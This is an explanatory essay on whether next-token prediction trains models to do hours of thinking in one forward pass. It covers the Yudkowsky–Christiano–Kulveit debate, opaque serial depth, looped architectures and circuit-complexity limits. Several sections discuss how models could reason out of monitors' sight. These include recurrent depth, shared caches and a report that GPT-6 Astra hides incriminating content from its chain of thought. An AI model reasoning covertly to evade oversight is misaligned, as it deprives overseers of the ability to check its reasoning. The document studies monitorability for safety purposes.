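# Does predicting finished human text force a language model to do hours of thinking in one step?

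## Why might predicting a finished text be harder than writing it?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the beginning of a document. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by making such predictions over and over. Developers make these models by training a neural network on an enormous collection of existing writing, much of it from the internet. People wrote some of it, such as chat messages and forum comments, more or less as they thought of it. But people usually spend hours or days on a published proof, a working program or an edited article, trying things that fail and fixing mistakes, and they publish only the end product.

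The model has to learn to predict both kinds of text with the same small amount of computation for each word. Some people have concluded that training must therefore teach models to do quickly what the writers did slowly. Whether that follows depends on details of how training works.

### How a model learns from text

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. To predict one token, it runs its network once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 96). Each layer does a modest calculation on the results of the layer below, and the top of the stack produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A layer can't start until the one below it has finished, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces its prediction.

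Training scores each prediction with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss at position t = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, the bar means "given all the tokens before it", and the loss is measured in nats. Suppose a text reads "17 × 24 = 408", where 408 is a single token. A model that has learned only that some three-digit number comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 of them, has a loss of ln 900, or about 6.8 nats, on that token. A model that computes the product and gives 408 a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats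 this over a vast amount of text.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the author's actual preceding text rather than from its own earlier predictions. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the model use every intermediate result the author wrote down. When predicting page 5 of a proof, for example, the model can use a lemma from page 2. But it gets no help with anything the author worked out and didn't write down.

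Nor does the model have any scratch paper of its own. Pretraining scores each prediction as it comes out of the forward pass, without any chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens and then reads back before it answers. A model can do that only when it generates text. It then picks a token, appends it, runs the network again on the longer text, and so on, so it could write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before it commits itself to 408. In pretraining, if the author's next token is 408, the model has to put its probability on 408 right there. (The network can look up calculations it made at earlier positions in the text, so some preparation can happen in advance. This adds work done in parallel, but it doesn't make the longest chain of steps any longer.)

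### Yudkowsky's argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting text is a different task from writing it. ("GPT" is OpenAI's name for its models, but Yudkowsky uses it for the whole type.) He was responding to the common belief that a model which learns to imitate human writing can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. If you ask someone to make up nonsense words, whatever comes to mind is a good human answer, but a predictor has to put probability on the particular nonsense that this person is about to say.

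Yudkowsky's examples make prediction hard for different reasons. Sometimes the writer has information that the predictor lacks. A scientist who writes up results has seen the experiment, and a reporter has seen the day's events. An example by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carried by the newsletter AGI Friday in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), has doctors recording case histories of a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever. The doctors only need to write this down, but to predict the fever from more than the fact that coughs and fevers often occur together in text, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. In other examples, the writer did an easy calculation, such as multiplying two primes or hashing a phrase, but printed the output before the input, so the predictor has to work backward.

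And sometimes the writer just had more time. Yudkowsky spends only a handful of sentences on this case. People crafted a lot of the text on the internet over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got", much like a person who has to speak off the cuff. A human can take an hour over a rap battle, and the loss favours a model that can come up with it on the fly. (Rap battles are an unlucky choice, as several commenters noticed, because people do improvise them. A proof would have served better.)

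Spelled out, the argument about time has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tokens in a finished text depend on long thought that the text doesn't show.
2. The loss is lower for a model that puts more probability on the result of that thought.
3. The prediction has to come out of one forward pass, with no written reasoning by the model before it.
4. So training pushes the network towards reaching in one pass what the author took hours to reach.

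In ordinary pretraining, a model has to make each prediction in a single forward pass. It is less clear that finished texts hide the thinking behind them, because they include much of the reasoning. If a proof says that n is even and the next line sets n = 2k, a predictor needs only a small step to get from one to the other. Prediction is harder when the author brings in a lemma after trying five others that failed, and nothing earlier in the text explains the choice. Finding out how often this happens would require examining real texts.

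One defender in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* offered computer code as the clearest case, since programmers go through many rounds of writing and fixing, while GPT often produces a correct program in one go. But generating a whole program takes GPT hundreds or thousands of forward passes, each with the code so far as its input. Producing a correct program this way is impressive, but it is much less than doing the programmer's thinking in a single pass.

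A model's loss goes down when it gets the right answer, but also when it gets better at spreading its probability over several plausible answers. So the premise about the loss is true, but it doesn't imply that solving the problem is the easiest way to improve.

Game-playing programs offer a precedent for this kind of pressure. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, while considering what a language model could be doing inside one pass. AlphaZero's network outputs probabilities for the next move only, but its training targets come from a slow search through possible continuations. dxu therefore expected the network's internal calculation to contain something recognizable as looking more than one move ahead. habryka worried that all of this has to happen within the pass, whereas most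 kinds of search run in loops. dxu granted that such a network eventually stops improving with more training, even though adding an actual search would still make it better.

If dxu is right about AlphaZero, a network can absorb some of a slow process, but only up to a limit, and one might expect roughly the same for text. The parallel is imperfect, because AlphaZero's network trains on the probabilities that the search assigned to the possible moves, while a published proof shows the step the author chose and usually nothing about the rejected ones.

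### Three different claims

People on both sides of this dispute have tended to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

A perfect predictor of human text would need to do slow thinking fast, and hardly anybody disputes this. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), an essay from the same circle of writers, credits both Cleo Nardo and Yudkowsky with the underlying point that the abilities of whoever produced a text don't set an upper limit on how well a system can predict it. The usual objection is that this is true but doesn't matter. A sceptic in the comments on Yudkowsky's post saw no reason to think that present architectures could get anywhere near perfect prediction with any realistic size or amount of data, and so saw no point in discussing what a perfect predictor would be like. Another commenter replied that what abilities could exist in a network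 of this type is a separate question from whether training is likely to find them.

A more useful claim is that training rewards models for improving on their current ability. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* interprets Yudkowsky this way. On this reading, the post is about how much the loss still falls as a model of roughly human ability improves, and has little to do with the lowest possible loss. The loss keeps falling after the model gets as good as the author. Another commenter added that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, but that many people get it wrong about text. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

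The third claim, that real models acquire the ability, doesn't follow from the other two. Training could reward the ability at every step without the model ever acquiring it. The model may have too few layers, gradient descent may not find the right calculation, or easier gains elsewhere may use up the network's capacity. A critic in the same set of reviews accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In the post's title and last line, Yudkowsky describes what GPTs *are*, but in the body he argues only that their training task is a prediction task. The criticism seems fair as a complaint about the wording. Yudkowsky also says it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different from being a human and harder. That is a claim about real models, and the difficulty of the task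 can't establish it by itself.

The same critic thought that by 2024 the question had little practical importance, because companies now train their models on synthetic data and human feedback as well as human text. This mix does make it harder to tell where a given ability came from. But the later stages start from a pretrained network, so what that network learned from finished text still matters.

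### Christiano and Kulveit

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky soon after the post appeared, agreeing that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But the loss function alone doesn't determine whether the model does its best thinking beforehand, *in order to* predict people's words, or *via* the prediction, as it produces the words of a person who is thinking.

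Christiano compares two ways of using a model to predict the outcome of a news story. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the words of a human who reasons step by step about the outcome and ends with an answer. If the second method works better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought, which lead to right answers for the model for the same reason they do for people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since models also pick up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that humans lack. Copying would hardly matter if models improved without limit, but he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so we have to study actual models to learn how much it matters.

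If a model is mostly clever *via* prediction, it still does slow thinking slowly, because it learned the steps from texts in which people wrote them down, and it has to write them down too. Compressing those steps would be cleverness *in order to* predict, and it would show up when the model has to answer at once.

Christiano also doubted that we can infer much about a system from the difficulty of a task it is nowhere near mastering. His example is a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that learns to win a third of the time hasn't learned to do anything that hard. This seems to be the objection that a defender of the argument about finished texts most needs to answer. A partial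 answer is that a reader who half understands a proof can already rule out some of the possible next lines, whereas a player in the encrypted game can only guess or break the encryption.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the post's conclusion that prediction doesn't cap a model at human level but thought Yudkowsky's argument for it was invalid. Brains, among other things, minimize errors in predicting their own sensory inputs, and without limits on resources that task is as open-ended as predicting the internet. Scott Alexander makes the same comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), where the brain learns by constantly trying to predict the next piece of sense-data. Kulveit therefore attributed the difference between humans and models to their data, how they are built, and the limits they work under, rather than to how hard their tasks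 are. Both face a problem of "cognitive economy", meaning how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error the most.

Kulveit concludes from this that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would lower its loss. A lottery prize doesn't make people able to predict the numbers. Kulveit made the same point to an opponent in the same thread by asking whether the offer of a million dollars for proving P ≠ NP (a famous conjecture in computer science) in the next five minutes had made them any smarter. The opponent answered that it hadn't, but that they had predicted their own sensory input rather well during those five minutes, sitting in a quiet room, and that gradient descent can change a network far more thoroughly than experience changes a brain.

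Log loss falls with partial progress, whereas the million-dollar prize for proving P ≠ NP is all or nothing. A model that doubles the probability of the right token lowers its loss on that token by 0.69 nats, whether the probability goes from 40% to 80% or from 1% to 2%. Training can therefore get started on a hard problem much more easily than the P ≠ NP example suggests, though this doesn't show that it will ever finish solving the problem.

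Kulveit argues that the simplest way to predict a writer's systematic mistakes is often to imitate the process that causes them, while random mistakes aren't worth modeling. Applied to finished texts, this suggests that a model with limited capacity would compress an author's slow thinking only where doing so reduces loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4's smart methods were a mixture of ones it had found independently because they help with prediction and ones it had picked up because human text already reflects them.

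### Does an answer sheet teach intuition?

In an earlier exchange, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger addressed the point about slow thought more directly than most of the replies to Yudkowsky. Roger had argued that GPTs by default think in plain sight, and compared the forward pass to human intuition and the chain of thought to deliberate reasoning. Intuition and the forward pass can each fit only a limited number of steps in a row. People and models get around this limit by producing a thought, making it available to the whole system, and producing the next one from there. Roger therefore expected models without a chain of thought to stay really bad at tasks that humans can't do by intuition at all, even with a lot of training.

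A commenter objected that human text contains the results of long thinking as well as the thoughts themselves. The answer sheet for a multiple-choice maths test, for example, lists the answers without the working. The commenter suggested that having to predict answer sheets should push a model to do by intuition what people do by deliberate reasoning.

Roger conceded that the incentive exists, and that a GPT run on a computer the size of a Dyson sphere (an imagined structure that captures all of a star's energy) would be far beyond humans at everything by intuition alone. Roger's original claim was about which route gets there first, and it assumed that what is hard for human intuition is also hard for a forward pass. Roger admitted exceptions where models have had enormous amounts of practice, such as next-token prediction, but expected the assumption to hold for the tasks that matter, because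 human intuition and a forward pass involve a number of consecutive steps of the same order of magnitude. Roger also predicted that people answering multiple-choice maths questions by gut feeling, immediately after hearing them read aloud at double speed, would far outperform GPTs until about when AI reached general human ability.

In the same discussion, Gwern Branwen described how learning from finished text can discourage a model from writing out its reasoning. When people asked GPT-3 a hard question with several steps, it usually answered at once and got it wrong. In its training text, an answer normally comes right after a question, without several paragraphs of working in between. GPT-3 copied that form and skipped the working, which it couldn't do in a single pass for a problem that was new to it. Only a small niche of human writing goes through a problem step by step, but a prompt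 in that style could get the model to do the same. Branwen also thought that each pass had a lot of spare capacity, because most tokens are easy to predict and the network runs all its layers anyway. If so, a pass could include compressed thinking without displacing other computation, as long as the thinking was learnable and short enough.

These people therefore disagree mostly about facts. The answer depends on how much consecutive work a model can do in one pass, and whether the thinking behind proofs and programs can be shortened to fit. It also matters how many tokens in real texts depend on thought that the author left out, and how much a model can reduce its loss on those tokens with less computation than the thinking would take. It would also help to know how well models do on hard problems when they must answer at once, though even a good score wouldn't show whether the skill came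 from finished texts, texts that show their working, or later training.

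## How many consecutive steps fit into one forward pass?

Yudkowsky's figure of 200 serial steps for GPT-4 was a guess at its number of layers. Layers are reasonable to count, but each one contains many smaller operations, and the model runs all its layers at every token of a long document. To find the longest chain of dependent steps behind a prediction, you have to know which earlier results each calculation can use.

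### How information moves in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. You can picture the calculation as a grid with a column for each token in the text and a row for each layer. Each cell holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, that encode what the network has computed so far at that point in the text. To fill a cell, a layer first uses an operation called attention to collect information from the row below, in the cell's own column and all earlier columns. A feed-forward stage then processes that information within the cell's own column.

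So information moves up the grid and can cross to later tokens on the way, but it never moves down. Suppose a model with 62 layers computes an intermediate result in layer 40 while reading the end of page 2 of a proof. On page 3, layers 41 to 62 can use that result at every token, but layers 1 to 40 can't. Any calculation that builds on it has to fit into those 22 layers.

A result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token. Chain of thought helps with long calculations because each token the model writes can start another pass through all 62 layers. With teacher forcing, the model can't pass results back even this way, because the next input is always the author's token.

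Because information never moves down to a lower layer, a longer text adds a lot of computation but hardly any consecutive steps. A document of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 columns, and the network can work in all of them at once, but a path from the first token to the last still passes through only 62 layers. Similarly, ten thousand clerks can add ten thousand pairs of numbers in the time one clerk needs for a single pair, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each line depends on the one before.

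### Opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind gave this limit an exact definition in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through something a human could read, such as a token. They are interested in safety, because people who monitor a model's written reasoning want to know how much thinking it could do elsewhere. For an ordinary transformer, opaque serial depth is also the maximum number of consecutive steps in one prediction.

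To measure it, they rewrite the network as a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a gigantic table of answers could replace any calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network isn't practical, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function within the size limit is an upper bound on the network's depth.

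Their small example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and puts out one number:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 2 steps, since the four neurons work at the same time.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds up the four products (2 steps, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums) and applies a ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
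- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although most people would say the network has two or three layers.

The count is far higher for a real model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the text. The last column assumes the longest text each model accepts.

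| Model | Layers | Bound on depth | Bound at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

This comes to between 170 and 190 elementary operations per layer, mostly because a layer has to add up long lists of numbers repeatedly. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds. In the 1B model, a typical layer has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 of that and the feed-forward stage for 28. Another 68 comes from four normalizations, which rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range, and the last 2 are simple additions. Few of these operations resemble a step in an argument, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean the 27B model can take that many steps of reasoning before it predicts a word.

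The table also shows how little the length of the text matters. Going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds 140 operations to the 27B model's longest path, or about 1%. In general, the depth of a transformer is

O(L (log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of numbers in each cell, and the O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Doubling the text or the width of the network only adds a small fixed amount to each layer.

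### Slow growth

In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a variant of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues allow an elementary operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they set stricter rules for what counts as readable. With these more powerful operations and some cleverer bookkeeping, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. The absolute numbers therefore depend heavily on convention. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their model designs secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, calculated the same way.

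Comparisons between models are more informative. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models, which anyone can download, has grown slowly in recent years, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. By that rule, a model that uses sixteen times as many parameters per token is only twice as deep. They project that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. No open-weight model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000 on their measure, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

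Some of this growth is an artefact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, gets about 12,200 of its depth from a normalization procedure that it repeats many times on just 16 numbers, without using anything learned in training. Such a procedure can't contain any hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a less clear case because its unusual depth comes from a substitute for ordinary attention, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning.

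If standard models have become much better at answering in one pass, extra depth probably explains little of the improvement. They would have to be using about the same number of consecutive steps more effectively, or doing more computation in parallel.

### Comparing a pass with an author's hours

The usual way to count a person's consecutive steps goes back to the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. In 1982 they pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture or a word in about half a second, so the brain must do this in about 100 steps. At that rate, it takes 200 steps a second, or 720,000 an hour. Someone who spends three hours on a 1,000-token proof spends an average of 10.8 seconds, or 2,160 neural steps, on each token.

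The author has about 35 times as many consecutive neural steps per token as Gemma 3 27B has layers (62), but only about a fifth as many as the model has elementary operations in a row (up to 11,662). Neither comparison is fair, because a neural step is a different unit from both. A neuron combines thousands of inputs, so by Google DeepMind's rules one step would count as roughly 15 operations: a multiplication, about 13 rounds of addition and a check of whether the neuron fires. That gives the author about 32,000 operations per token, nearly three times the model's maximum, but the conversion is too crude to show a clear advantage for either on the average token.

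Authors don't spend the same time on every token, though. Most tokens in a proof take only as long as typing them, but a few come after an hour of searching for the right lemma. That hour contains 720,000 consecutive neural steps, over 11,000 times the number of layers in Gemma 3 27B. Even if you count each neural step as a single elementary operation, which is about the most generous assumption for the model, the hour still contains some 60 times as many consecutive operations as the pass. A model of this kind can't replay such an hour in one pass, so if it predicts the lemma well, it must do so in fewer consecutive steps.

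The hours an author spent on a problem are no guide to the minimum number of consecutive steps it requires. Authors spend much of their time on failed attempts, many of which a wide network could in principle consider in parallel. They also get tired and reread what they have written. A model trained on many similar proofs may recognise the right lemma without any search, as an experienced mathematician might. For some problems, though, complexity theory gives reasons to think that no method has few enough consecutive steps to fit into one forward pass.

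### Architectures with more steps

All of this applies to standard transformers. A model with more consecutive steps per token would need less compression, and researchers have tried several ways to build one.

A looped transformer, also known as a transformer with recurrent depth, runs through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. In a September 2026 article, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs through its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer only once, but a second run through 22 layers takes about as much computation as 22 additional layers would. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two runs because further runs brought small gains and made training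 slower and less stable.

A looped model's extra runs, unlike a chain of thought, are available in pretraining, so the model gets more steps for every prediction it learns to make. The number of runs can also vary by token. The Universal Transformer, from 2018, could learn to stop early at some tokens and continue at others, and Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, has a small learned component that sets the number of runs for each token. In principle, such a model could use many runs to predict the lemma and few to predict the "the" before it.

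The research Raschka summarizes suggests that extra steps help most with problems that take several steps to solve. A 3.5-billion-parameter looped model's scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept rising. Another group found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much a model could memorize.

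The most useful evidence on whether prediction rewards more consecutive steps comes from a September 2026 paper on a design called SMELT. This design runs the middle half of a model's layers twice and makes the model narrower, so that the computation per token stays about the same. The looped version needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict new text equally well. The extra depth therefore helped, but the modest gain suggests that a shortage of consecutive steps is not the main limit on prediction. However, running half the layers twice is a very small change compared with an hour of an author's thinking.

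Continuous latent reasoning allows many more consecutive steps. Meta's COCONUT takes the list of numbers at the top of the network and feeds it back in at the bottom, without turning it into a word. The model can repeat this many times before it writes anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the total depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions, a model the size of Gemma 3 27B would perform nearly 12 million consecutive operations. By the rough conversion above, that is about as many as an author performs in an hour.

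Recurrent networks, which dominated language modelling before transformers, also carried hidden results from one token to the next, so their depth grew with the length of the text. But they had to process a text in order during training, whereas a transformer can learn from every token of a document at once. A recent design, the full-bandwidth transformer, restores some of this recurrence by combining each new token with the final hidden result from the previous token. Raschka reports that this design shortened a 1-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on mathematics problems without a loss of accuracy, but that the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

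Text diffusion models start with a block of blanks or random tokens and revise the whole block in a series of rounds, instead of writing from left to right. When only tokens pass from one round to the next, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of just one pass, because a person could read every intermediate version. Sheffield and colleagues agree, but they exclude models such as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which carries hidden numbers from round to round along with the text.

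Opaque serial depth is not a good measure of the budget for diffusion models. A diffusion model that revises a sentence 50 times has had 50 passes to get it right, whether or not the drafts were readable. In training, however, such a model typically has to restore a corrupted text in a single pass, and it gets the extra passes only when people use it. It therefore faces much the same demand as an ordinary transformer, which is to get from an unfinished text to the author's finished one in one pass.

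### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, because it could let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, also said that OpenAI had used the method for part of the model. Kahn wrote that OpenAI researchers had criticised the original report and said the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

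That is a journalist's paraphrase, so it doesn't amount to confirmation. In a reply that Raschka quotes at length, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some looping, but points out that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still described the looping as a claim by reporters. They noted that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

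OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but it gives other explanations. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, without mentioning the architecture. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline in monitorability to this control and to the model's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence rather than to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists better pretraining among the causes, because it makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. If that is right, pretraining has been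 teaching models to do more in a single pass, as the argument about finished text predicts, although Pachocki doesn't say which texts or skills are responsible.

A statement about the depth of the computation graph also leaves open whether depth can build up from one token to the next. Transformers store results from earlier tokens in a cache for later tokens to use. Baert (2026) explains in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* that some looped models save memory by letting different runs share the same cache space. An early run at one token can then read what a late run computed at the previous token. This breaks the rule that information never moves down, so the chain of hidden steps can grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few runs. Baert argues that OpenAI's reassurance doesn't exclude this, since the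 company hasn't said how Astra's cache works or whether its figure is for one token or a whole text.

Baert also found that Astra could do chains of mental arithmetic about three times as long as any other OpenAI model tested. A shared cache could explain this, but so could better use of an ordinary pass. A reader in the discussion thought that OpenAI's statements would be close to outright lies if it were sharing a cache. Without a shared cache or something like it, doubling the depth makes little difference to the comparison with human authors, because it would only reduce the shortfall from at least 60 times to at least 30.

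## What can be proved about problems that one pass cannot solve?

A language model can't replay an author's hour-long search for a lemma in one pass, but there may be a shorter way to find the same lemma. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies which problems can be solved in few steps. Its theorems cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and researchers have applied several of them to transformers.

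### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit passes a string of zeros and ones through a network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path, as in the count for Gemma 3. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study how size and depth grow with n in families that have one circuit for each input length n.

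The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve with these four kinds of gate, a constant depth, and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The depth can be 5 or 5,000, as long as it is the same for every input length. All the gates except NOT gates can take any number of inputs.

MAJORITY gates let these circuits count. To test whether at least 30 of 100 bits are 1, you connect all 100 bits to a MAJORITY gate, along with 41 extra inputs that are always 1. The gate outputs 1 when at least 71 of its 141 inputs are 1, which happens exactly when at least 30 of the original bits are 1. A hundred such tests side by side give the exact count in a fixed number of steps. Once a circuit can count, it can also add up long lists of numbers, multiply and sort at constant depth. Without MAJORITY gates you get a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits provably can't take a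 majority vote.

Three larger classes matter here. NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow like log n. L contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of working memory proportional to log n, and P those it can solve in a time that grows like a fixed power of n. Each class includes the ones before it:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. They believe the other classes in the chain are all different too, but that is much harder to prove.

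### A transformer as a shallow circuit

The central theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0 in one pass. "Limited" means that each number inside the network has a length in bits proportional to log n, which is enough to count the n tokens in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this theorem and many variants.

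The proof builds a circuit that simulates the transformer. In each cell of the grid of layers and tokens, attention calculates a relevance score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of what the earlier cells contain. The circuit can calculate all the scores at once, then use MAJORITY gates to add as many as n numbers at constant depth. The feed-forward stage only multiplies and adds within one cell. Each layer therefore has a constant depth c regardless of text length, and L layers have depth cL. The number of gates stays polynomial in n because a layer compares at most n² pairs of tokens. Google DeepMind's bound on opaque serial depth grows slightly with text length only because it counts additions two numbers at a time.

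The theorem holds for any weights, so training can't produce an exception, but it does depend on the model's numerical precision. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a stricter limit, if the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the text. Real models round to 16 or even 8 bits. But Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that with a fixed number of bits a model can't spread its attention evenly over a text that keeps getting longer, so most theorists allow log n bits.

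### Five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and you get a long list of instructions, each either "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front". The task is to give the final order.

Tracking the cups is easy if you can write down their order after each instruction. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD, and swapping the first two again gives BEACD. Each new order depends only on the previous order and one instruction. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are two instructions, so a table with 240 entries covers every step, and a small transformer that writes out its steps can follow a list of any length.

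A model that has to answer at once can work in parallel. A swap followed by a move has the same effect as a single rearrangement, turning ABCDE into EBACD. So the model can combine all the instructions in pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. Each extra round needs more layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't use this method on lists beyond some length.

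Sometimes there is a faster method. If every instruction is "move the last cup to the front", you only have to count the instructions and take the remainder after dividing by 5, which a TC0 circuit can do. With four cups and both instructions, a more elaborate kind of counting still works. Nobody has found such a method for five cups, and there is good reason to think none exists. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that any NC1 circuit can be turned into a polynomial-length list of rearrangements of five objects whose combined effect gives the circuit's output. A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore provide one for every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

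### What remained unproved in 2026

Most complexity theorists think TC0 and NC1 are different, but they were far from a proof at the start of 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) assumes the separation for one of its results and calls it widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reported that nobody had strong lower bounds even for depth-three circuits with MAJORITY gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that TC0 might still equal P.

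AI systems then proved a great many theorems in the autumn. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote the next day, in *Open No More* (2026), that none of them brought P versus NP any closer. One result does concern a class in the chain above, showing that random choices don't help a computer whose memory is limited to log n, but it doesn't bear on whether TC0 is smaller than NC1. Fortnow's list of theory results from the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has no title announcing such a separation. More lower bounds followed in late November, including one for matrix multiplication. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, writes that he had never expected that bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and he now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Such a proof wouldn't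 settle the question about the cups, which are easily within P, but the methods behind it might.

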